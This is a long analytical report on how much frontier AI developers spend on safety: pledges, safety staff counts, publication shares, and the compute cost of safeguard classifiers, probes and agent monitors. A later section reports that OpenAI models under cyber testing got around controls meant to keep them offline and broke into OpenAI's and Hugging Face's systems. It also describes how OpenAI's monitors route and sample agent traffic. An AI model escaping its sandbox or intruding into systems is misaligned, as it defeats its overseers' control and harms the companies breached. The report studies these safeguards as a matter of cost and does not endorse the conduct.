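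In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the gift brought the fund to more than £27 million (about $34 million) and that most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI said it would have no influence over which projects were chosen. It also argued that outsiders can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, which is a good reason for a company to fund them even if it has a large safety team.

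Set against OpenAI's expected compute bill of $50 billion for 2026, the sums look like this:

| Pledge or gift | Amount | Equivalent in OpenAI's compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, no time frame | $25 billion | 6 months |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | $1 billion | 7 days |
| Resilience grants, all four areas | $130 million | 23 hours |
| Model safety, if it received a quarter of those grants | $33 million | 6 hours |
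| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | 80 minutes |

OpenAI's longer-term promises to its suppliers are larger still. In 2025 it committed to spend $600 billion on computing power, according to *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (Chivers, 2026). That is 24 times what the Foundation has pledged to all its causes.

The comparison somewhat understates the grants. The Foundation's money comes from its stake in OpenAI, not from the company's compute budget, and outside researchers spend much of their funding on salaries. At $300,000 a year each, $33 million would pay about 110 researchers for a year, several times as many as the Superalignment team had when it ended. But they would need access to powerful models, and OpenAI itself said that some alignment research depends on developers' large-scale compute and advanced models.

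### What makes a pledge checkable

OpenAI could have made its 2023 promise easy to check by stating a total, such as 20 million chip-hours, instead of a fraction of an amount it kept secret. A minimum for each year would have shown by mid-2024 whether the company was falling behind. OpenAI would also have needed to define which work counted, which is the hardest part to enforce. Gan points out that compute is easy to detect and measure, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but adds that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

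Pledges of money also need a definition. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to help protect essential services from cyberattacks. Part of that is subsidised access to OpenAI's own products. A $100 discount on a product that costs $15 to provide can be counted as $100 in a pledge, so this commitment may cost OpenAI much less than a $1 billion grant would cost the Foundation.

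Someone also has to report the result, preferably someone whose pay doesn't depend on the company. The Foundation's directors are poorly placed to do so, since nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI would be better. In September 2026 Altman promised them the same access as employees, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November fall short of that. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The first assessments cover how models behave and whether safeguards work, so they are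 unlikely to show how much of the promised compute OpenAI has delivered, and the deadline is seven months away.

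## Estimates from outside: staff counts, publications and questionnaires

Since most developers won't say what they spend on safety, outsiders estimate it by counting employees with safety jobs, sorting published research by topic, and sending the companies questionnaires. None of these methods measures spending directly, and the results for a single company can differ by a factor of four or more.

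### Staff counts

In early 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI about their safety staff. The companies declined to give numbers, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that the firm found 373 people working full time on safety, at most 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies.

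Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, including security and protecting users' mental health as well as alignment. It also counted some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Bug hunters are often not employees, so they can raise the safety count without raising the total headcount. But a search of public profiles misses anyone who doesn't describe their job online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low and again declined to provide their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of its people whose job is to reduce risks. If Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the share at the four companies would still be below 7%.

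*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a survey of the whole field, gives much lower numbers: 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, in full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). It counts only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's research, and called the resulting figures intuitive guesses. Several readers thought they were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author kept revising the figures for past years upwards, and suspected that the true current total was 50 to 100% higher.

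The figure of fifteen people for OpenAI looks especially doubtful. Later that year, the company named seven safety research teams and projects in its answer to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute published the answer in its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025). Fifteen people would be about two per team or project, unless many of them worked on several.

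xAI has supplied a number itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the company reported three AI safety engineers and one person working on product safety.

Converting these counts into shares of all employees takes some guesswork, because few company totals are available for the dates of the counts. Anthropic's shares below are based on its 5,300 employees in September 2026 and are probably too low, since it had fewer employees at the time of each count. Google DeepMind's shares are based on Mint's figure of about 4,000 employees. The totals for OpenAI (3,000 to 5,000) and xAI (1,000) are assumptions.

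| Developer | Safety staff | Who was counted | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together | 373 | People whose public profiles suggested safety work, early 2026 | At most 3.4% |
| Anthropic | 119 | The same | At least 2.2% |
| Anthropic | 40 | Technical safety teams, 2025 | At least 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | The same | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | 15 | The same | 0.3% to 0.5% |
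| Meta | 5 | The same | Under 0.1% |
| xAI | 4 | Staff reported by the company, mid-2025 | 0.4% |

Meta's share is not very informative, because AI is only part of its business. For the other four companies, the narrow counts add up to 89 people, less than a quarter of what Glass.ai found. Hiring between 2025 and 2026 may explain some of the gap, but differences in definition probably explain more. An engineer who builds filters for Claude would belong in Glass.ai's count but might not in the field survey's.

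At the largest developers, total staff is growing fast, partly because of sales. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related roles had grown in a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open jobs and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. They did not separate safety from other research, and they warn that job listings show which roles a company wants to fill, not who already works there. One listing might lead to ten hires or none. Hiring like this can lower the share of staff who work on safety even if no safety researcher leaves. If Tarnmoor, the hypothetical developer with 300 safety staff among 2,000 employees, hired 1,000 salespeople, that share would drop from 15% to 10%.

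Headcount is also a poor guide to influence, because it counts an influential employee the same as a new recruit. According to Mint, one person was the main author of Anthropic's "Constitution", the 84 pages of moral guidelines the company uses to shape how Claude behaves.

### Publications

Researchers can study a developer's publications without the company's help. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025) and 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025). For Google DeepMind, Finke used the company's index of publications, which held 233 papers and started in 2023.

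Finke gave each title to Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, and asked how likely it was that the piece concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the probability of safety to zero or one, so a title rated at 55% counted fully as safety research and one rated at 45% didn't count. Finke fitted a curve to each company's results to show how the safety share had changed.

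OpenAI's share had risen, and Google DeepMind's seemed to have risen slightly, though much of Google DeepMind's output was still about applications and experimental capabilities. Anthropic's share had clearly fallen, which surprised Finke most. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that a newcomer judging by current output might rank Anthropic level with OpenAI.

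The samples are too small to support a firm ranking. Finke calculated 90% confidence intervals, which show how far chance alone could have moved each share, and Finke notes that the companies' intervals overlap or almost overlap. A rough calculation shows why. For a share *p* measured on *n* publications, the margin of error at this level is about:

1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Anthropic's 86 posts over five years come to about 17 a year. If half were about safety, the margin of error for a single year's share would be 20 percentage points either way. It would be 34 points for OpenAI, with about six posts a year, and 9 points for Google DeepMind, with about 78 papers a year. Finke's curves also draw on neighbouring years, which narrows the margins, but a few posts could still change the order of the companies.

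More data wouldn't fix every problem with Finke's count, which treats all publications as equal even though a paper in an index can be much less substantial than a post on a company's front page. OpenAI also seems to be choosier than Anthropic about what it posts. Finke thinks Google DeepMind's share is probably the closest to how its researchers actually spend their time. Finke also suggests that Anthropic's decline may be harmless, because the teams behind products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, may simply have started to publish more.

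Readers of the study also found that Finke's program had missed a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, so it undercounted the company's safety work. They pointed out that developers keep private most of their research on making language models more capable, because rivals could use it. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share compared with companies that do little of it. One reader argued that the important number is safety's share of the work on the most advanced language models, and that outsiders can't work it out from public sources. Finke largely agreed that the study had measured something accurately but hadn't shown how closely it was related to safety effort.

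A simple count of safety papers, unlike a ratio, isn't affected by companies keeping capability research secret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes such a count, based on a collection by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety practices. The count covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from models pursuing the wrong goals. It includes work on interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but excludes the documents that companies release with each model and papers on chatbots' factual errors.

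| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| January–May 2026 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 4 |

The institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

These counts show the opposite of Finke's trends. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's safety papers nearly doubled while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's fell. Both results can be true, because Anthropic could have published more safety research while increasing its other posts even faster. The missing alignment blog would have widened the difference. Some of the change in the 2025 paper counts could come from a change in who selected the papers, because Stein-Perlman's collection ends in July 2025 and the institute's staff added the later ones.

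Safety research has grown quickly across the field. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 9 AI safety papers in 2019. ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026, before NeurIPS had taken place. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. A language model classified the papers by their titles and abstracts, so these counts depend on how it separated safety from related subjects such as fairness.

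That growth is weak evidence about company budgets, because most of the papers come from universities and other outside groups. Of 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107, OpenAI's 74 and Anthropic's 51, together at most a tenth of the total. Anthropic ranks last of the three here but first in the institute's count, probably because it publishes much of its safety research on its own websites without submitting it to conferences.

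### Questionnaires

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute asks the largest AI developers how many people they have working on safety, as part of grading them for its AI Safety Index. In April 2026 it emailed 35 questions to nine companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

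Most of the questions concern policies, such as how employees can report a danger and what access outside testers get. The closest question to one about safety budgets asks each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work, and estimate how many researchers and engineers they have in full-time equivalents. Companies are asked to count each person only once and to separate work on the safety of current products from longer-term research. If companies answered in full, outsiders could compare their safety staff using a common definition.

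No large developer has done so in the last two editions.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teams, no number | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Anthropic | No answer | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Meta | No answer | No answer | Teams, no number |
| xAI | 4 | No answer | No answer |
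| Z.ai | Confidential | 20–30 | 10 or more |

The safety staff count reported by Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, fell by half in 2026, probably because the company described its staff differently. Its December answer covered three teams, including the one that handles post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. In July it named only a "Safety Center" that works on filters and on preventing jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Its figure of "10 or more" is also a minimum.

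Guesses tend to take the place of these missing answers. Wiki-style websites list percentages for developers' safety budgets, sometimes with a range for each company. These figures are the writers' own guesses, and repeating them on other sites doesn't make them evidence.

The index's grades are expert judgments, not a measure of resources. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for the most extreme risks), governance, and information sharing. They worked from 37 indicators, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within its area. Out of a maximum of 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five companies scored below 1.

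Some of these indicators cost a company almost nothing to satisfy. It can improve its grade by publishing a whistleblowing policy or completing the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. Protecting a model's weights from theft can be very expensive, but the institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in this because they rarely disclose it. A company could therefore spend heavily on security without any effect on its grade.

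Two indicators in the existential safety area, the number of safety papers and support for outside researchers, come closer to measuring resources. Under the second, the institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic and OpenAI both give outside researchers credits for using their models, typically worth about $1,000 at Anthropic and at most $1,000 at OpenAI. A thousand such grants would total only $1 million at list prices.

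The experts also gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly better grades for their safety frameworks because both have dedicated safety teams, although neither had published a framework. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. That fits the four people xAI reported in 2025, but the company didn't answer in 2026 and may have hired more since. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. It also has to take companies' answers on trust.

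### Why the measures disagree

Anthropic has the most safety papers in the institute's count, but a falling safety share in Finke's study. At least 2.2% of Anthropic's staff work on safety by Glass.ai's count, while Anthropic's own measurement put safety at about 6% of its research compute. These findings could all be accurate, because each depends on something besides safety effort.

The safety share of a company's publications depends heavily on what it keeps secret. Suppose Tarnmoor's 300 safety staff and 700 capability researchers each finish one project a year. The company publishes half of the safety projects, because they help the whole field, but only 5% of the capability projects, because they would help its rivals. That makes 150 safety papers and 35 capability papers, so safety is 81% of what Tarnmoor publishes, although safety staff are only 30% of its researchers. If the company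 then publishes 15% of its capability projects to advertise its products more, the safety share falls to 59%, even though its staffing and safety budget haven't changed.

Conversely, a count of papers can miss a whole safety team, because people who build filters and block jailbreaks often produce no publishable research. Z.ai reported at least ten people working on safety, yet the institute found no safety papers from the company.

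Safety's shares of staff and compute are usually calculated from different totals. Anthropic's workforce includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, while its research compute excludes the chips that serve customers. If a third of its 5,300 employees worked on research, the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted would equal nearly 7% of them, close to safety's share of research compute. The one-third figure is an assumption, and some of the 119 probably aren't researchers, but changing the total is enough to remove most of the apparent gap between the two shares.

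Even a perfect headcount would miss much of the spending because it leaves out compute. If each of the 119 people Glass.ai counted at Anthropic cost $1 million a year, they would cost about $60 million in half a year, less than a sixth of the estimated $390 million for safety compute.

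## The measured running cost of filters and monitors

Developers have published better figures for the running cost of filters and monitors than for any other kind of safety spending. An engineer can measure the compute a filter uses without deciding which employees count as safety staff. The published overheads range from about 1% to a little over 20%. Much of the variation comes from how often a system uses the check that needs the most compute.

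### How a filter works

A safeguard classifier, often a small language model retrained for the job, scores how likely a text is to be harmful, and the service blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which used two classifiers. One scored each request before Claude answered it. The other updated its score for the answer with every token (a word or part of a word) Claude wrote, so the service could cut off a harmful answer partway through.

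The classifier's cost grows in proportion to use because it has to process the same text as the main model. A language model performs about two calculations per token for each of its weights. A classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion calculations per token, and a main model with 27 billion weights needs about 54 billion. If the classifier checks everything, it adds about 15% to the compute, regardless of the number of conversations.

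The formula for overhead is:

overhead = compute used by the filter ÷ compute used by the model it covers

For Tarnmoor, the hypothetical developer, that is $80 million ÷ $1.92 billion, or 4.2%. If Tarnmoor kept the same filter but switched to a main model that cost twice as much to run, the percentage overhead would halve even though the filter had not improved.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

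Most people who use a chatbot want help with homework, code or letters, so a thorough check of every conversation wastes most of its compute. Developers save money by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive check only on what the cheap one flags. If *c1* is the cost of the cheap check, *c2* the cost of the expensive one, and *p* the fraction of traffic that the cheap check flags, the average cost is:

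cost = *c1* + *p* × *c2*

Suppose the main model uses 100 units of compute on a conversation, a cheap check uses 1 and an expensive check uses 20. Running the expensive check on every conversation adds an overhead of 20%. If it runs only on conversations the cheap check flags, and the cheap check flags 5% of them, the two checks use an average of 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per conversation, an overhead of 2%. If the cheap check flags half of them, the overhead is 11%. Running the cheap check first saves compute as long as it flags fewer than 95% of conversations.

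The cheap check can be allowed many false alarms because a flag triggers the expensive check, not a refusal. Missed cases are more serious because they never reach the expensive check. Developers therefore set the cheap check's threshold low and accept a larger *p* than the amount of real misuse would justify.

### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, built for maximum protection, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then switched to a smaller Claude model for the classifiers and trained them on many more examples of harmless text. The improved version added 23.7% to the compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

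Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% by applying costs per token to a random sample of Claude.ai queries and assuming that the software ran efficiently. The filter covered only chemical weapons. When they used the same methods for a wider range of weapons, including biological and nuclear ones, the refusal rate was about 1.74%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the older pair of classifiers with a single one that judges each answer together with the request that led to it. Their first version caught more misuse but needed 50% more compute. They then put a check that uses less compute in front of it, first a small classifier and later a probe. In the table, 100 stands for the compute used by a version of the older pair.

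| Filter | Compute used | Traffic sent to the expensive check | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | No second stage | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | No second stage | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, large one second | 27.8 | About 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, large classifier second | 3.5 | About 5.5% | 0.050% |

The formula explains most of the savings. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and flagged about 10% of the traffic, so the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounted for 77% of this, so even flagging nothing would have reduced this cost by only 23%. Any large further saving had to come from a cheaper first check.

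A linear probe is among the cheapest possible checks to run. While a model works on an answer, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned from harmful and harmless examples, then adds up the results. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, about 21,000 times fewer than a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. With *c1* close to zero and *p* at 5.5%, the running cost falls to 0.055 times that of the large classifier. This is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

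Newer models and better engineering also lowered the running cost. Replacing the large classifier with a more recent one had already cut it to a third before Cunningham and colleagues added the first stage.

Anthropic puts the overhead of the finished system at roughly 1% if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. The 23.7% was measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which belongs to a smaller and cheaper line of models, but the filter itself also seems to have become much cheaper to run. The table compares the filters with one another, and applying its 3.5% figure to the 23.7% gives 0.8%, close to Anthropic's 1%, although the older pair in the table differed slightly from the 2025 system. On a main model that cost a third as much to run as Opus 4.0, the new system's overhead would be about 3%.

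### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and open filter models

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested filters for requests for help with cyberattacks. They note that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the main one could double the cost. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. The combined system allows requests that the probe scores very low, blocks those it scores very high, and sends the rest to a language model. When the probe sent about 8% of requests to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars were wide.

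Kramár and colleagues also report that a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. With a nearly free probe and *p* at 8%, the formula gives about a twelfth. The figures may differ because they come from different thresholds, or because requests vary greatly in length, with some in these tests running to about a million tokens. If the probe sends Flash mostly short requests, 8% of requests can need far less than 8% of the compute. For calculating a bill, *p* should therefore be the share of text sent to Flash rather than the share of requests.

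The two companies' costs aren't directly comparable. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a roundup of research papers from January 2026, points out that Google DeepMind's filter checks only requests, while Anthropic's also checks answers. Google DeepMind's filter also deals with a harder subject, because an attacker's request can look almost the same as one from somebody defending a network.

OpenAI has given a much higher figure for some of its products. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner, which works through a written policy step by step before it judges a text. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. If that total included the safety reasoning, the overhead on the remaining compute was up to 19% (16 ÷ 84). These are maximums, so the average was lower. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict rules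 and a lot of compute for checking, then adjusts the rules as it learns what the real risks are.

Companies can download a filter and run it themselves. OpenAI released two open versions of its tool, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Users write their own policy and can change it without retraining the model. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the smaller version did as well as the larger one or slightly better on two public tests, so a company with similar needs may gain little from paying to run the larger one.

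OpenRouter's marketplace page *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists the smaller model at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. Suppose a deployer's policy is 2,500 tokens long, a typical conversation has a 1,000-token request and a 500-token answer, and the filter writes 500 tokens of reasoning. Each check then costs $0.00045, or $450 per million conversations. If the main model charges a hypothetical $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, those million conversations cost $10,500, and the filter adds 4%. With a budget model at a hypothetical $0.10 and $0.40, they cost $300, and the filter adds 150%. A deployer with a cheap chatbot therefore has a much stronger reason to put a small classifier in front of the filter, as OpenAI does with its own tool, or to omit the filter.

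### The cost in refused requests

Filters also block some of customers' harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues measured the rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. With so few cases, the true rise could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. The successor refused 0.05% of queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Some of those queries may have deserved a refusal, so it wrongly refused at most 0.05% of requests.

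Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The drop is smaller when measured against the version of the older filter that Cunningham and colleagues ran for comparison, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Their last step, replacing the small classifier with a probe, cut the compute by 87% but added about 140 refusals per million queries.

The costs of these refusals and of compute can be roughly compared as shares of revenue. Anthropic earned nearly $7 of revenue per dollar of compute that served customers. At that rate, the first filter's 23.7% compute overhead costs about 3.5% of revenue, and the second's 1% overhead costs about 0.15%. If a refused request simply earns nothing, the share of revenue lost equals the share of traffic refused. That is 0.38% for the first filter, about a ninth of its compute cost, and 0.05% for the second, about a third of its compute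 cost. A customer who gives up on the product after several refusals costs far more than the refused requests.

Customers whose normal work resembles misuse are the most likely to trigger false alarms, even when the average rate is low. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of everyday prompts, but 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a far more expensive filter, flagged fewer everyday prompts (0.3%) but more of the harmless security questions (14.1%) and conversations (19.7%).

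When Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds, they gave a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a percentage point of missed attacks, because real attacks are rare and almost all other users would notice the false alarms. They gave false alarms on harmless security questions a twenty-fifth of the weight of those on ordinary traffic. A developer that sold mainly to security firms would probably choose different weights.

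### OpenAI's monitors after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model used only internally, and says the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's monitors for this kind of misbehaviour weren't switched on in the tests where the breach began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's later description of its monitoring.

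OpenAI announced much wider monitoring on August 18. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely by kind of work. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach, though the breach had shown how urgent they were.

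The monitors add 20% to the compute they cover, so if they cover a fraction *f* of OpenAI's compute, they add 0.2*f* to the total. The last column of the table applies this formula to the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, treating the monitoring as an addition to that sum. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* reports in its headline that AI companies devote 20% of their resources to alignment problems, but explains in the text that the figure isn't a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers.

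| Fraction of compute covered (*f*) | Compute added (0.2*f*) | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $0.5 billion |
| 10% | 2% | $1 billion |
| 25% | 5% | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | 10% | $5 billion |
| 100% | 20% | $10 billion |

Constantin notes that OpenAI hasn't said how large *f* is. In August the rule covered tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It also covered all other tool use by Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released. Reinforcement learning alternates between running the model on tasks and adjusting its weights, and only running the model counts as inference. The monitored fraction was therefore smaller than the share of compute that went to these training runs.

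Coverage has grown since then. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers in September, it wrote in the model's safety report that it had extended the monitoring to all of the model's tool use outside the company, "with significant compute cost". By November the monitors covered frontier models in most internal and external settings, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The cost of monitoring has probably risen with *f*, but perhaps by less than 20% of the newly covered compute, because OpenAI checks some work much more thoroughly than the rest.

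Most monitored traffic first passes through probes, and an AI reviewer examines what they flag, along with a random 5% of what they don't, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent looks into the case in more detail. The random sample changes the formula, because the fraction that gets an expensive check becomes:

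*p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

If the probes flag 5%, the reviewer gets 9.75%, so the sample nearly doubles the number of reviews. OpenAI includes the sample because it doesn't yet know whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

The most important reinforcement learning runs and OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, go straight to the reviewer without passing through the probes. For this work *p* is effectively 1, which helps explain how OpenAI's overhead can be twenty times that of Anthropic's filter. Suppose the reviewer needs a fifth of the compute used by the agents it checks, and the probes are free. The overhead is then 20% for work that skips the probes and about 2% for work that passes through them. If 10% of OpenAI's compute gets the full review and another 40% goes through the probes first, monitoring adds 2.8% to the total. Applying the 20% overhead to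 the whole 50% would overstate the increase as 10%.

Monitoring agents is also harder than filtering a chatbot. A filter can often assess a request and its answer from a few pages of text, whereas an agent may work for hours, and each of its steps can look innocent until they are considered together. Diario TI reports that when OpenAI replayed the July breach with its current monitors running, they alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. That was more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran the replay itself and had designed the monitors with this breach in mind, so a real case in September is better evidence. Within 15 minutes, the monitors caught a model reaching the internet from a training run.

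OpenAI has said it won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin. In August this was a modest promise, because much of the monitored work was the company's own research, which had no customer to bill. The promise matters more now that the monitors also check customers' agents. If OpenAI keeps it for those agents, the cost will reduce its profit margin, though customers could still pay through higher overall prices.

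### Why a falling filter bill may mean efficiency

If Anthropic's current filter had covered all its customer traffic in the first half of 2026, its 1% overhead on the $2.38 billion of compute would have cost about $24 million. The 2025 filter, with an overhead of 23.7%, would have cost about $560 million. The current filter's cost is more than 95% lower because its overhead is lower, so a fall in filter spending does not by itself show that Anthropic is less committed to safety.

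Anthropic doesn't seem to have saved money by weakening the protection. Cunningham and colleagues hired people to attack both systems. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on a version of the older filter, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average in the new filter, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the new filter may be no stronger than the old one.

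A developer can also cut costs in ways that reduce protection. It could raise the first threshold so that fewer conversations get the expensive check, or stop filtering for some subjects. OpenAI starts with strict rules and adjusts them later, which could lower costs because the company has learned which risks are real or because it has become less careful. An outsider can't tell which from the overhead alone, and would also need to know which subjects the filter covers, how much traffic gets the expensive check, and how often the filter misses harmful requests in tests.

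### What overhead leaves out

Overhead includes the cost of running a filter but not the cost of building it. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have sorted into safe and unsafe, and it has to be retrained when the rules change. A model that reads the policy at every check avoids this retraining but uses more compute each time. Its overhead looks worse partly because it includes work that a traditional classifier's overhead leaves out. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than models that read the policy.

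Probes are cheap to run but can be difficult to train. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs 100 times from random starting points and kept the best version. Training on very long texts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. They avoided most of that expense with a design that learned from short texts and still worked on long ones. A probe also relies on one model's activations, so a developer that releases a new model every few months has to keep training new probes.

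Overhead also leaves out staff costs, both for building and maintaining the filter and for reviewing flagged cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, though many presumably spent only part of their time on it. If building and maintaining the filter took ten full-time staff at $1 million a year each, that would add $10 million to a yearly compute bill of about $48 million. A developer with a hundredth of Anthropic's traffic would pay less than $500,000 a year to run the same filter but might need a team of the same size. A low overhead can therefore leave out nearly all of a small developer's costs for the filter.

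OpenAI's 20% likewise excludes rebuilding its research systems to keep models off the internet, which the company says came at "great cost". It also excludes investigating the breach. Experts told Fortune that the compute for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is less than three hours of OpenAI's expected compute spending for 2026, but it doesn't include the engineers' time.

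## What testing, red-teaming and delay before release cost

Most testing costs come before release, whereas filters cost money for as long as customers use a model. Tests are cheap for the largest developers, which can buy a serious evaluation for less than they spend on compute in an hour. Finding skilled evaluators is harder than paying them, and delaying a release to wait for their results can cost far more than their salaries.

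### The price of an evaluation

Specialists first write the tasks, decide what counts as success and check that each task can be solved. The model then attempts each task several times, since it may fail once and succeed on the next try. People or programs grade the attempts. Evaluators may also need to know how well people do on the same tasks, or how much more people can do with the model's help.

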